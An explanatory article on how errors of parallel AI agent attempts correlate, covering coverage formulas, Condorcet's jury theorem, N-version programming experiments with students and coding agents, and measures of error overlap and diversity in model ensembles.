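# Correlated errors and the effective independence of parallel agent attempts

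## What does it mean for parallel attempts to be independent?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps. It opens files, runs commands, reads the results and chooses the next step, until it has a final result. In the glossary for its coding agent Codex, OpenAI describes an agent as a worker that "reasons over context, uses tools, and completes a task". An attempt is one complete run of an agent at a task, from instructions to final result. Parallel attempts are several runs at the same task, carried out side by side, from which a person or program then takes one result.

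People run several attempts because the result of a single run depends partly on luck. A language model picks its words by weighted random draws, so the same agent with the same instructions may repair a program on one run and break it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests that grade each repair. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run per task they counted. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, which is meant to make the draws non-random.

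Vendors now offer multiple attempts at a task as a product feature. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* describes an option for up to four attempts at one task, and Cursor's *3.0 · Changelog* announces a command that gives one task to several models at once, each with its own copy of the code. According to *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026), a programmer can steer an agent in conversation but not one that works unattended in the cloud, so the programmer chooses among finished attempts instead.

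The value of extra attempts depends on how the final answer is chosen. If a verifier, such as a test suite or a proof checker, can tell correct attempts from wrong ones, a single correct attempt is enough. The relevant measure is then coverage, also written pass@N, which is the share of tasks on which at least one of N attempts is correct. Without a verifier, the usual method is a plurality vote, which returns the most common answer. When all the attempts come from one model, this is called self-consistency. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) reports entering such a system in a mathematics contest. The model gpt-oss-120b made eight attempts at each problem, with identical prompts and different random seeds, and a weighted vote picked the answer. Nitarach attributes part of the system's lost points to problems where a correct answer was among the eight but lost the vote, which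 a perfect verifier would have prevented.

### Two results that assume independence

The case for coverage rests on a short calculation. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the result of another. Then all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and coverage is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.5, ten attempts give a coverage of 99.9%.

For votes, the corresponding result is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, with juries and assemblies in mind. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of them correct, and each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. With p = 0.6, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 voters about 98%. This follows almost directly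 from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes settles near p, which is more than half. If p is below one half, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong, for the same reason.

Agents often face questions with many possible answers. The correct answer can then win a plurality with well under half of the votes, provided the wrong attempts scatter over different answers. Voting can therefore work with less accurate attempts than in Condorcet's two-option case, but having more possible answers doesn't make the attempts independent.

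### Independent given the task, dependent across tasks

An agent's probability of success differs from task to task, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. It might be 90% on one task and 50% on another. Here, θ is the probability that one attempt by a given agent solves a particular task. Because θ varies by task, "independent" can mean two different things.

Attempts are independent given the task if, once the task is fixed, knowing the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the result of another. Each attempt has the same probability θ of being correct. Fresh samples from one model at fixed settings are independent in this sense almost by construction, as long as they share no files, messages or temporary faults.

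Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked whether attempts at the same problem are independent in practice. They used a public log in which the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered 500 competition mathematics problems in five separate sessions, 256 times per problem in each. If something made the attempts within a session tend to succeed or fail together, a problem's success rate would vary between sessions by more than chance allows. They found almost no such extra variation. With the problem fixed, the correlation between attempts was about 0.0007, on a scale where 0 means that results coincide no more often than they would by chance and 1 means that they always coincide.

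The negative correlations that Nitarach reports within single problems carry no information about whether the attempts are independent. The formula compares a batch of N attempts with that batch's own average, so it always gives −1/(N − 1) when the batch contains both successes and failures. For eight attempts that is −0.143, one of the values Nitarach lists.

Independence across tasks is a much stronger condition. It requires that, over a set of tasks, attempts fail together no more often than their average failure rates predict. Attempts can be independent given the task and still badly violate this condition.

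Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy for it, with θ = 0.9, and half are hard, with θ = 0.1, so its average success rate is 0.5. Someone who knows only that average and assumes independence across tasks would expect two attempts to both fail on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of tasks, and ten attempts to all fail on 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.

The true co-failure rate, the share of tasks on which every attempt fails, is the average of the rates for the easy and hard halves. Two attempts both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 on an easy task and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on a hard one, so the co-failure rate for two attempts is 41%. With ten attempts, the easy tasks contribute almost nothing, but all ten attempts fail on a hard task with probability 0.9^10, about 0.35. Since half the tasks are hard, the co-failure rate is about 17%. Coverage is therefore about 83%, compared with the 99.9% given by the formula.

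No attempt in this example influences any other. The failures coincide because a failure is a clue about the task. Before the first attempt, the task is as likely to be easy as hard. After one failure the odds are nine to one that it is hard, and the chance that the next attempt fails has gone up from 50% to 82%. Further attempts do keep helping, since even a hard task yields one time in ten, but it takes about 60 of them to reach the coverage that the formula assigns to ten. (Researchers express such losses as an effective number of attempts, the number of independent ones that would serve some stated purpose equally well.)

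A majority vote between two options doesn't improve accuracy here. A large vote is almost always right on the easy tasks and almost always wrong on the hard ones, so its accuracy stays at 50% however many attempts take part. Condorcet's theorem doesn't cover an average success rate of exactly one half, but it can be misapplied if the mix changes slightly. If 60% of the tasks are easy, the average success rate is 0.58 and the accuracy of a large vote levels off at 60%, whereas putting 0.58 into the theorem would suggest that the vote is nearly infallible.

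### The same gap in real agents

Both kinds of task in the example occur in practice. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two issues from the web framework Django that one agent tried ten times each. It solved one of them nine times and the other once. In the same study, the models Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each attempted each of 500 tasks ten times, and had a mix of successes and failures on only 40.6% and 34.8% of the tasks respectively. On the rest, all ten attempts succeeded or all ten failed.

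Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 can be compared directly with the coverage formula because both record three attempts per task. *GameLogicBench* (2026) tests coding agents on the logic of running games, and *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tests them on scientific software at the command line. The third column below shows 1 − (1 − p)^3 for each average p.

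| Model and benchmark | Solved in one attempt | At least once in three, if independent across tasks | At least once in three, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max, game logic | 45.4% | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| GLM-5.2, game logic | 34.7% | 72.2% | 48.6% |
| Kimi-K3, game logic | 34.7% | 72.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, scientific software | 22.8% | 54.0% | 27.9% |

The contrast is sharpest in the last row, where two further attempts at every task raised the share of solved tasks by about five points, while the formula predicted thirty-one. The failures also cluster by subject. In 20 of the 46 software families, none of the three attempts solved any task. GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 have the same average but different coverage, so the average alone is not enough to determine how much retries help. That also depends on how θ is distributed across tasks.

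Successes, like failures, coincide more often than they would under independence. Qwen-3.8-Max solved 27.8% of the game-logic tasks in all three attempts, while its average success rate would imply 9.3% if the attempts were independent. This correlation helps anyone who needs an agent to work every time. Anthropic's rule of thumb that an agent with a 75% success rate passes three trials in a row about 42% of the time is right for a single task with θ = 0.75. If the 75% is an average over tasks, half with θ = 0.95 and half with θ = 0.55, the agent passes all three trials 51% of the time.

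The half-easy, half-hard example has an error correlation of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the log where the correlation within a problem was practically zero, Bay and Yearick found 0.40 when they pooled the attempts over all 500 problems. They found 0.41 to 0.61 for two older models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, on school and competition mathematics. Coding agents seem to have higher values. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 runs with Qwen3-Coder-480B, Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5, and found values between 0.71 and 0.82 for four combinations of model and harness (the program that connects a model to its tools). All these values depend on the benchmark as well as the model, and the same agent would have a value near zero on a benchmark whose tasks were all equally hard for it.

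### Why the two senses get confused

Papers on agents can describe the same kind of data as independent or not independent without contradicting each other, because the answer depends on whether they hold the task fixed or generalise from a sample of tasks. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, holds the task fixed. It estimates from eight attempts how often k fresh ones would all succeed, and notes that this reading requires attempts to be independent given the task and a fixed configuration. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) generalises from fifteen tasks, with five attempts at each, and states that attempts on the same task are not independent. It therefore resamples whole tasks, since counting every attempt separately would make the error margins about 1.5 times too narrow.

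Philosophers have found the same ambiguity with human voters. In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) argues that one defence of the theorem fails because it justifies competence for a case picked at random but independence for a particular case. Judges are said to be competent because they are surely right in more than half of their cases. They are said to be independent because, once the case is fixed, with its evidence and its courtroom, nothing remains that could link one judge's error to another's.

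The objection largely applies to agents too. A benchmark score above 50% shows competence over a range of tasks, while separate random draws give independence on a single task. Applying Condorcet's theorem to a single task requires θ to be above one half on that task, and Dietrich argues that finding this out may be harder than finding the right answer. If the task varies instead, competence is easy to defend, but the attempts are no longer independent. Dietrich asks the reader to imagine learning that 99 of the first 100 voters were wrong. The natural conclusion is that the evidence in this case is misleading and that the last voter is probably wrong too.

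Independence also depends on what counts as part of "the task". Dietrich includes every common cause, meaning every fact that can affect more than one vote, even the temperature of the courtroom. If the description leaves out the heat, a hot day that dulls all the judges makes their errors correlate even on a fixed case. *Independent opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes four notions of independent opinion, and which one applies depends on how causes such as shared evidence reach the people involved. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016), a later review, finds a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence.

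Independence across tasks is usually the kind that matters to someone deciding whether to run more attempts, because θ is unknown when a new task arrives. Separate containers and separate copies of the code protect independence given the task, because they keep attempts from interfering with each other. They don't provide independence across tasks, because they don't make a hard task any easier.

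### Where shared failures come from

Task difficulty is the broadest source of shared failure, and part of it comes from the model, since every attempt inherits the same misconceptions from the training data. The prompt can also be at fault. When a frontier model fails a task in all of a hundred trials, Anthropic suspects a broken task before an incapable agent. Tools and the environment can make several attempts fail at once, as when they hit the same memory limit. Communication also links attempts, sometimes before they begin. In Mux's *Best of N*, a parent agent studies the task and prepares shared context for its sub-agents, so an early mistake can reach them all. A permanent fault in the prompt lowers θ but leaves the attempts independent given the task, whereas an overloaded server that ruins one batch but not the next makes attempts in the same batch dependent even given the task.

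## Why do programs written separately fail on the same inputs?

Engineers of safety-critical systems faced shared failures long before anyone ran AI agents in parallel. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) traces N-version programming to a 1978 proposal by Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis. Several teams each write a program to the same specification without communicating. All N versions run on every input, and the system uses the output that most of them give. Each version corresponds to an agent's attempt, and each input to a task.

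N-version programming adapts an idea from hardware, where two working copies of a component can outvote a third that breaks. Identical copies of a program would all contain the same bugs, so the versions need different code. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two programs and disconnected the system if their outputs diverged. Swedish State Railways had signals that turned red when two programs disagreed. Some advocates also hoped for savings. They argued that testers could compare the versions' outputs instead of working out the right answers, since two programs were unlikely to share a mistake, and that each version could be less reliable than a program that had to work alone. In 1986, Knight and Leveson pointed out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that all these arguments require the versions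 to fail independently. Nobody had yet run an experiment designed to test that assumption.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the specification for a program that forms part of a missile defence system. The program reads up to 100 radar points and checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each student wrote the program separately in Pascal, and each version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Each version got a different set of tests, because a common set would have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of 241 output values differed from a reference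 program's.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. If version i fails with probability pᵢ and failures are independent, the probability that no version fails is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). A similar sum gives P₁, the probability that exactly one fails, so the probability that two or more fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over a million inputs, this predicts 127 coincident failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

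Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 2,297 inputs and one from Irvine failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared about two, but they shared 325.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others, checking whether three points lie on a line, tested for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot 180. Programs that shared a mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but only eight times did it make more than one of them fail on the same input. The forgotten 180 degrees caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another,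 and the first program failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the faults more fully and, according to Ron and colleagues, traced most of the coincident failures to a few kinds of fault, mostly in particular geometric computations.

Knight and Leveson thought the programs probably failed on the same inputs because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They didn't blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

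The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Advocates of N-version programming criticized it, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that some of the criticisms misstated what the two researchers had done. They had concluded only that an N-version system may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, and did not claim that it never works.

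### Shared difficulty as a variance

Eckhardt and Lee had already offered a theoretical explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They consider the population of all programs that programmers might write to a given specification. Let q(x) be the share of that population that fails on input x. (With inputs in place of tasks, q is 1 − θ.) Developing a version then amounts to drawing a program at random from the population.

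Two separate draws are independent given the input, so both versions fail on input x with probability q(x)². For an unknown input, the probability that both fail is the average of q² over all inputs, written E[q²]. The variance of q is by definition E[q²] − (E[q])², which gives

P(both fail) = E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q).

Independence predicts only the squared mean. If some inputs are harder than others, the variance is positive, so separately written versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never communicate. For the half-easy, half-hard agent of the previous section, q has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, and 0.25 + 0.16 gives the 41% found there.

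For reliable programs, the variance can be by far the larger term. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs. One of them makes up 99% of use, and no version fails on it. On the other four, q is 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. A randomly chosen version fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail 0.0034% of the time, but they actually both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. When one version fails, the other also fails with probability 64%.

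Eckhardt and Lee stress that a low failure rate does not indicate that programs fail independently, because the correlation depends on how unevenly failures are spread over the inputs. They also note that the formula describes an average over possible versions, so two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs.

The same model covers majority votes. If q(x) never exceeds one half, a vote does at least as well on average as a single version. If q(x) exceeds one half on some inputs, adding versions can make the vote less reliable, as in Condorcet's theorem. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, the failure rate falls up to seven versions and then rises. In a more favourable population, a vote of five reduces failures about a hundredfold, whereas independent failures would have given a reduction of more than a hundred-thousandfold.

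### Two methods and a covariance

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every version comes from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop that assumption. A manager can force diversity, for instance by giving team A a different programming language or testing method from team B. Each method then has its own difficulty function, q_A(x) and q_B(x). On a fixed input both versions fail with probability q_A(x)q_B(x), and averaging over inputs gives

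P(both fail) = E[q_A q_B] = E[q_A] E[q_B] + Cov(q_A, q_B).

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative. Suppose method A has q = 0.1 on half of the inputs and 0.9 on the rest, and method B has the reverse. Each method fails half the time, but a version from A and a version from B both fail on only 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 25%, and two versions from the same method would both fail on 41%. Forced diversity can therefore, in principle, produce fewer joint failures than independence would.

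There is little evidence that the failures of separately written programs are negatively correlated in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller computed the correlation for two sets of data. It was positive in the Knight-Leveson data and negative in an experiment where researchers had planted the errors. Littlewood and colleagues call that experiment rather contrived. Developers of a real system could not count on a negative correlation without measuring it.

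Mixing methods also has a weaker benefit that doesn't depend on such luck. Since (q_A − q_B)² is never negative, E[q_A q_B] can't be larger than the average of E[q_A²] and E[q_B²]. So if AA pairs and BB pairs fail together equally often, AB pairs fail together no more often than they do. But if B is much worse than A, an AB pair can be worse than an AA pair. The guarantee also applies only where one correct version is enough. Littlewood and colleagues point out that mixing methods can even do harm when three versions decide by majority vote.

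### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus reran the Knight-Leveson experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models, each in one of five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). Each model wrote one program from the original specification in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 programs. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with smaller and open-weight ones. All of them are older than the strongest models of December 2026.

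Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, twelve didn't deliver the required program, five produced programs that crashed, and four produced programs that gave wrong output. The 48 passing programs were then run on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven of them never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

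That ratio of 3.7 understates the dependence, because about three quarters of the 115 expected coincidences involve the worst program. Without it, the prediction drops to about 30, while at least 419 of the observed coincidences remain. Within single languages, the excess ranged from 17 times the prediction for Python to 155 times for Pascal.

One geometric mistake caused the failures on those 419 inputs. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, the circumcircle is much larger than the smallest containing circle. The reported counts imply that 18 of the 48 versions contained this mistake and that 16 of those failed on exactly those 419 inputs. These versions came from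 several vendors' agents and were written in all three languages.

The acceptance tests were unlikely to catch the fault, because a fault that appears on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of going undetected in 200 random tests.

Ron and colleagues also compared the versions in pairs, using the coefficient φ, the correlation between two versions' errors over the million inputs. It equals 1 when both versions fail on exactly the same inputs and is undefined if either never fails, which leaves 210 pairs. φ was 1 for 34 of the 52 pairs from the same harness (65%) and for 87 of the 158 pairs from different harnesses (55%). The share was also 55% for pairs in different languages. Changing the harness or the language therefore made perfect overlap only slightly less common. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the different combinations were too similar as methods to have different difficulty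 functions.

The paper attributes most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures, in versions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stem from an ambiguity about how to compare angles. It fits the circumcircle error less well, because the requirement that points fit inside a circle is clear, and the agents' programs tested something else. That error looks more like the students' forgotten 180 degrees, a plausible but wrong shortcut, and models trained on much the same text may well share such shortcuts. The experiment can't settle this, because it used one specification and only one program per combination, so it doesn't show how much two programs from the same combination would have differed.

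### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 versions, 17,296 in all, and counted a group as failing on an input when at least two of its three versions failed. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single versions to 68% of groups. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

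Much of the fall in the mean comes from one program. Without the version that failed 10,469 times, the other 47 average about 173 failures and groups of three drawn from them average about 123, an improvement of 29% instead of 66%. Protection against an occasional terrible version is still useful, because nobody knows beforehand which version it will be. This one failed on about 1% of inputs, and a program that bad still passes 200 random tests about one time in eight. But voting did little against the common fault. Nearly all of the 131 remaining failures come from groups in which at least two members had the circumcircle mistake.

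On the 419 inputs, q is about 18/48, or 0.375. Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, a vote of three programs gets such an input wrong nearly a third of the time, and a vote of nine drawn from the same population would still get it wrong about 22% of the time.

Voting had worked much better for the students. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated the same averages from the Knight-Leveson data.

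| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Coincident failures, predicted and observed | 127 and 1,255 | 115 and 429 |
| Mean failures per million, one version | 698 | 387 |
| Mean failures per million, vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| The same two means without the worst version | 354 and 32 | 173 and 123 |

The agents' programs were flawless more often than the students', but a vote among three agent programs failed more than three times as often as a vote among three student programs. The agents made fewer different mistakes, but more than a third of their programs had the same one. The students made many different mistakes, most of which a vote could correct.

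Voting can therefore still be worthwhile, sometimes highly so, when failures are strongly correlated. *N-version design versus one good version* (Hatton, 1997) compares spending a fixed budget on one excellent program with spreading it over several ordinary ones that vote. Hatton concluded that the several versions are the better choice even though they don't fail independently, especially where failures are expensive. Littlewood and colleagues explain that, on this argument, voting reduces failures by a larger factor than even state-of-the-art development of a single version can. Hatton also expected the advantage to grow as the required reliability rises.

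Littlewood and colleagues doubted that it always would. They imitated a better development process by removing the worst of the 27 student versions one after another. Compared with a single version, a vote of three reduced failures 19-fold at the start, 7-fold after four removals and 92-fold after fifteen, which on the whole supports Hatton. An experiment with 20 other programs, run under six conditions, suggested the opposite. Voting reduced failures 64-fold in a condition where single versions failed on 0.6% of inputs, but only about twofold where they failed on 0.004%. Neither the quality of the versions nor their being written by separate teams determines the gain from voting, so it has to be measured for each system.

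Coding agents have made it cheap to produce additional versions, which favours Hatton's side of the comparison, but they have also made it cheap to look for one good version. None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests failed on any of the million inputs, so a developer who knew to choose Codex for this job would have gained nothing from a vote.

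## How is the overlap between two agents' errors measured?

Most measures of shared failure start from two agents and a count of the tasks that each gets right. Suppose agents A and B each make one attempt at the same 100 tasks, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 60 | 15 |
| **A wrong** | 10 | 15 |

Agent A fails on 25% of the tasks and agent B on 30%. If their failures were independent across tasks, they would both fail on 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of them. In fact, they both fail on 15%, twice as many.

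### Six ways to summarise the table

Researchers usually reduce the four counts to a single number. Below, a is the number of tasks both agents get right, b the number only A gets right, c the number only B gets right, d the number both get wrong, and N the total.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | (b + c)/N | 0.25 |
| Double fault | d/N | 0.15 |
| Error-set overlap (Jaccard index) | d/(b + c + d) | 0.375 |
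| φ correlation | (ad − bc)/√[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] | 0.378 |
| Yule's Q | (ad − bc)/(ad + bc) | 0.714 |
| Cohen's κ | (agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) | 0.375 |

Disagreement is the share of tasks that exactly one agent gets right. It doesn't distinguish tasks both agents solve from tasks both fail. If the counts for both right (60) and both wrong (15) were swapped, disagreement would still be 25%, and φ, Q and κ wouldn't change either, but the share of tasks that at least one agent solves would drop from 85% to 40%.

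Double fault is the share of tasks that both agents fail, so it determines their joint coverage. It doesn't show whether they fail together more often than their error rates predict. For example, two independent agents that each fail on 40% of tasks would have a double fault of 16%. Error-set overlap, which divides the shared failures by the tasks that at least one agent fails, also depends on the agents' error rates. For two independent agents, it is about 0.05 if each fails on 10% of tasks and 0.33 if each fails on half.

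φ is the error correlation of the earlier sections. It is 0 under independence, but its maximum depends on the two accuracies, since agents with different numbers of failures can't fail on exactly the same tasks. Suppose A still solves 75 tasks, and a much weaker agent C solves only 30, all of them among A's 75. Then φ is again 0.378, the same as for A and B. Yet B solves ten tasks that A misses, whereas C solves none. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, corrects for this by dividing φ by the highest value that the two accuracies allow. The result is 0.43 for A and B and 1 for A and C. Subtracting it from 1 gives the number of A's failures that the weaker agent solves, as a share of the number expected under independence. For B that is 10 out of 17.5, or 57%.

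Yule's Q is 1 whenever one agent solves nothing that the other misses, as with A and C. Q is always at least as far from zero as φ, so it can make a moderate dependence look strong.

κ compares how often the agents agree with how often they would agree by chance, where agreeing means that both are right or both are wrong. A and B agree on 75% of tasks, and chance would give 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60%, so κ is 0.15/0.40. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call this use of κ "error consistency". They wanted to know whether image-recognition networks and people fail on the same pictures. The networks' errors were very consistent with one another but, on two of the three kinds of altered image they tested, barely more consistent with people's errors than chance.

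κ also has a concrete interpretation, which Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, worked out. If two agents are equally accurate, κ is the probability with which one would have to copy the other's result, right or wrong, and otherwise act independently, to produce the observed overlap. Unequal accuracies add a correction factor. The table for A and B is what would result if B copied A's result on 40% of tasks and otherwise succeeded two thirds of the time. No copying needs to take place, of course. Like φ, κ has a ceiling that falls as the accuracies move apart, and it is 0 whenever exactly one agent is perfect, however bad the other is.

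### What a table of right and wrong results leaves out

None of the six measures takes into account whether two wrong answers are the same wrong answer. For coverage this doesn't matter, but for a vote it can decide the outcome. If two of three agents fail with different answers, the vote is a three-way tie, and if they give the same wrong answer, they win. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Fifteen models voting together reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best member's 90.5%, although at least one of them was right on 98.4% of questions. (Other measures do compare the wrong answers, and some use the probabilities that models assign to each option.)

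Pairwise tables are also not enough for a group of three or more. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that they can't determine how often every member fails. Suppose each of three agents fails on half of the tasks and every pair fails together on a quarter, so that φ is 0 for every pair. At least three situations fit that description:

| How failures fall | All three fail | Majority is right |
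|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12.5% of tasks | 50% of tasks |
| Exactly two agents fail on 75% of tasks, none on the rest | 0% | 25% |
| Exactly one agent fails on 75% of tasks, all three on the rest | 25% | 75% |

The second row has the best coverage and the worst vote result, and the third row has the reverse. The pairwise measures are identical in all three rows, so measuring how a group of three performs requires counting the group's results directly.

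### Accurate agents agree because they are right

Two agents that make independent errors and are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of tasks, because both are usually right. Two such agents with 60% accuracy agree on only 52%. If diversity is measured by how often agents disagree, the weaker pair looks five times as diverse, even though the errors are independent in both pairs. Many scores that researchers call "diversity" therefore partly measure accuracy, a problem known as the capability confound.

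For disagreement and double fault, the link is exact. A's error rate is (c + d)/N and B's is (b + d)/N, so their mean error is

½[(c + d)/N + (b + d)/N] = d/N + ½(b + c)/N.

The mean error rate of two agents is their double-fault rate plus half their disagreement rate. For A and B, that is 15% + 12.5% = 27.5%. The identity also holds for larger teams if each measure is averaged over all pairs.

Researchers use regressions to find out whether diversity or accuracy explains a team's gain from voting. A regression that includes mean error E, double fault F and disagreement D can't separate their effects, however much data it uses, because E = F + ½D. If it predicts the gain as αE + βF + γD, then adding 1 to α while subtracting 1 from β and ½ from γ leaves every prediction unchanged.

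Leaving E out of the regression doesn't remove accuracy from it either, because βF + γD equals 2γE + (β − 2γ)F. With E held fixed, each additional point of double fault means two points less disagreement, so a paper that reports both that teams gain more when they share fewer failures and that they gain more when they disagree more has reported the same finding twice.

### An audit of 31,900 teams

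In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), Kim tested how large this confound is in real data by giving 30 language models 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. The models' accuracy ranged from 49% (GPT-4o mini) to 85% (Qwen3.6 Plus), and all of them are weaker than the best models of December 2026. The analysis used the 356 questions for which every model gave a readable answer.

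Kim then formed every possible team of two, three or four models, 31,900 in all. A team's vote counted as correct if more than half of its members were right, and its gain was the accuracy of the vote minus the accuracy of the team's best member. Kim compared this gain with five diversity scores, including disagreement, double fault, error-set overlap and what Kim calls strict diversity. Strict diversity is the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, averaged over the team's pairs. For A and B it would be 40%.

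Among the 4,060 teams of three, strict diversity had a rank correlation of 0.991 with mean error, so ranking teams from highest to lowest strict diversity is almost the same as ranking them from least to most accurate. The correlation is this high because the models' errors overlap so much, not because it is mathematically necessary. On a second benchmark, TruthfulQA, the correlation was 0.988.

In the raw correlations, teams whose members disagreed more had smaller gains (−0.67), but disagreement was high mainly in teams with weak members, who can outvote a strong one. When Kim controlled for the accuracy of the best member and the team's mean accuracy, the correlation became +0.29. The same controls changed the correlation for strict diversity from −0.65 to +0.34, but a more flexible control for accuracy reduced it to +0.09.

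Only double fault kept its sign throughout. Teams whose members failed together more often gained less from voting, with a correlation of −0.43 when both accuracies were controlled. The correlation ranged from about −0.18 to −0.57 across benchmarks, question sets and selections of models, and was close to zero among nine models from Chinese developers. It was also much weaker on hard questions, where people presumably most want a team's help. Double fault was also of little use for picking winning teams. Kim measured it on half of the questions and used it to predict which trios would beat their best member on the other half. It ranked a winning trio above a losing one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

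Only 9.98% of the three-model votes beat their best member, although every team had at least one member that was right on some question the best member got wrong. This comparison is slightly biased against the vote, because Kim chose the best member using the same questions on which the vote was judged, which favours models that were lucky on them. Choosing the best member on one half of the questions and comparing on the other half raised the figure to 18.7%. The rate for all 31,900 teams, 1.27%, is less informative because, under Kim's voting rule, a two-model team can never beat its better member and a two-two split among four models counts as wrong.

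### The same result in older classifiers

Kim's findings largely match those of Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), who studied much simpler programs in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*. They compared ten diversity measures, including disagreement, double fault, φ and Q. In simulated teams where all members were about equally accurate and all pairs about equally dependent, every measure had a rank correlation of at least 0.94 in absolute value with the vote's gain over the best member.

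Kuncheva and Whitaker then trained 14,700 teams of three classifiers to recognise malignant breast tumours, with each member using different features of the cells. Accuracy and dependence now varied freely, and no measure had a correlation above 0.38 with the gain from a majority vote. Double fault had the wrong sign, as teams that shared more failures gained slightly more, perhaps because weak teams had more errors to correct. The researchers concluded that designing for diversity is sensible but that how to measure it usefully was still unsolved. Shipp and Kuncheva (2002) had found that double fault tracked majority votes reasonably well, which didn't surprise them because double fault is indirectly tied to accuracy.

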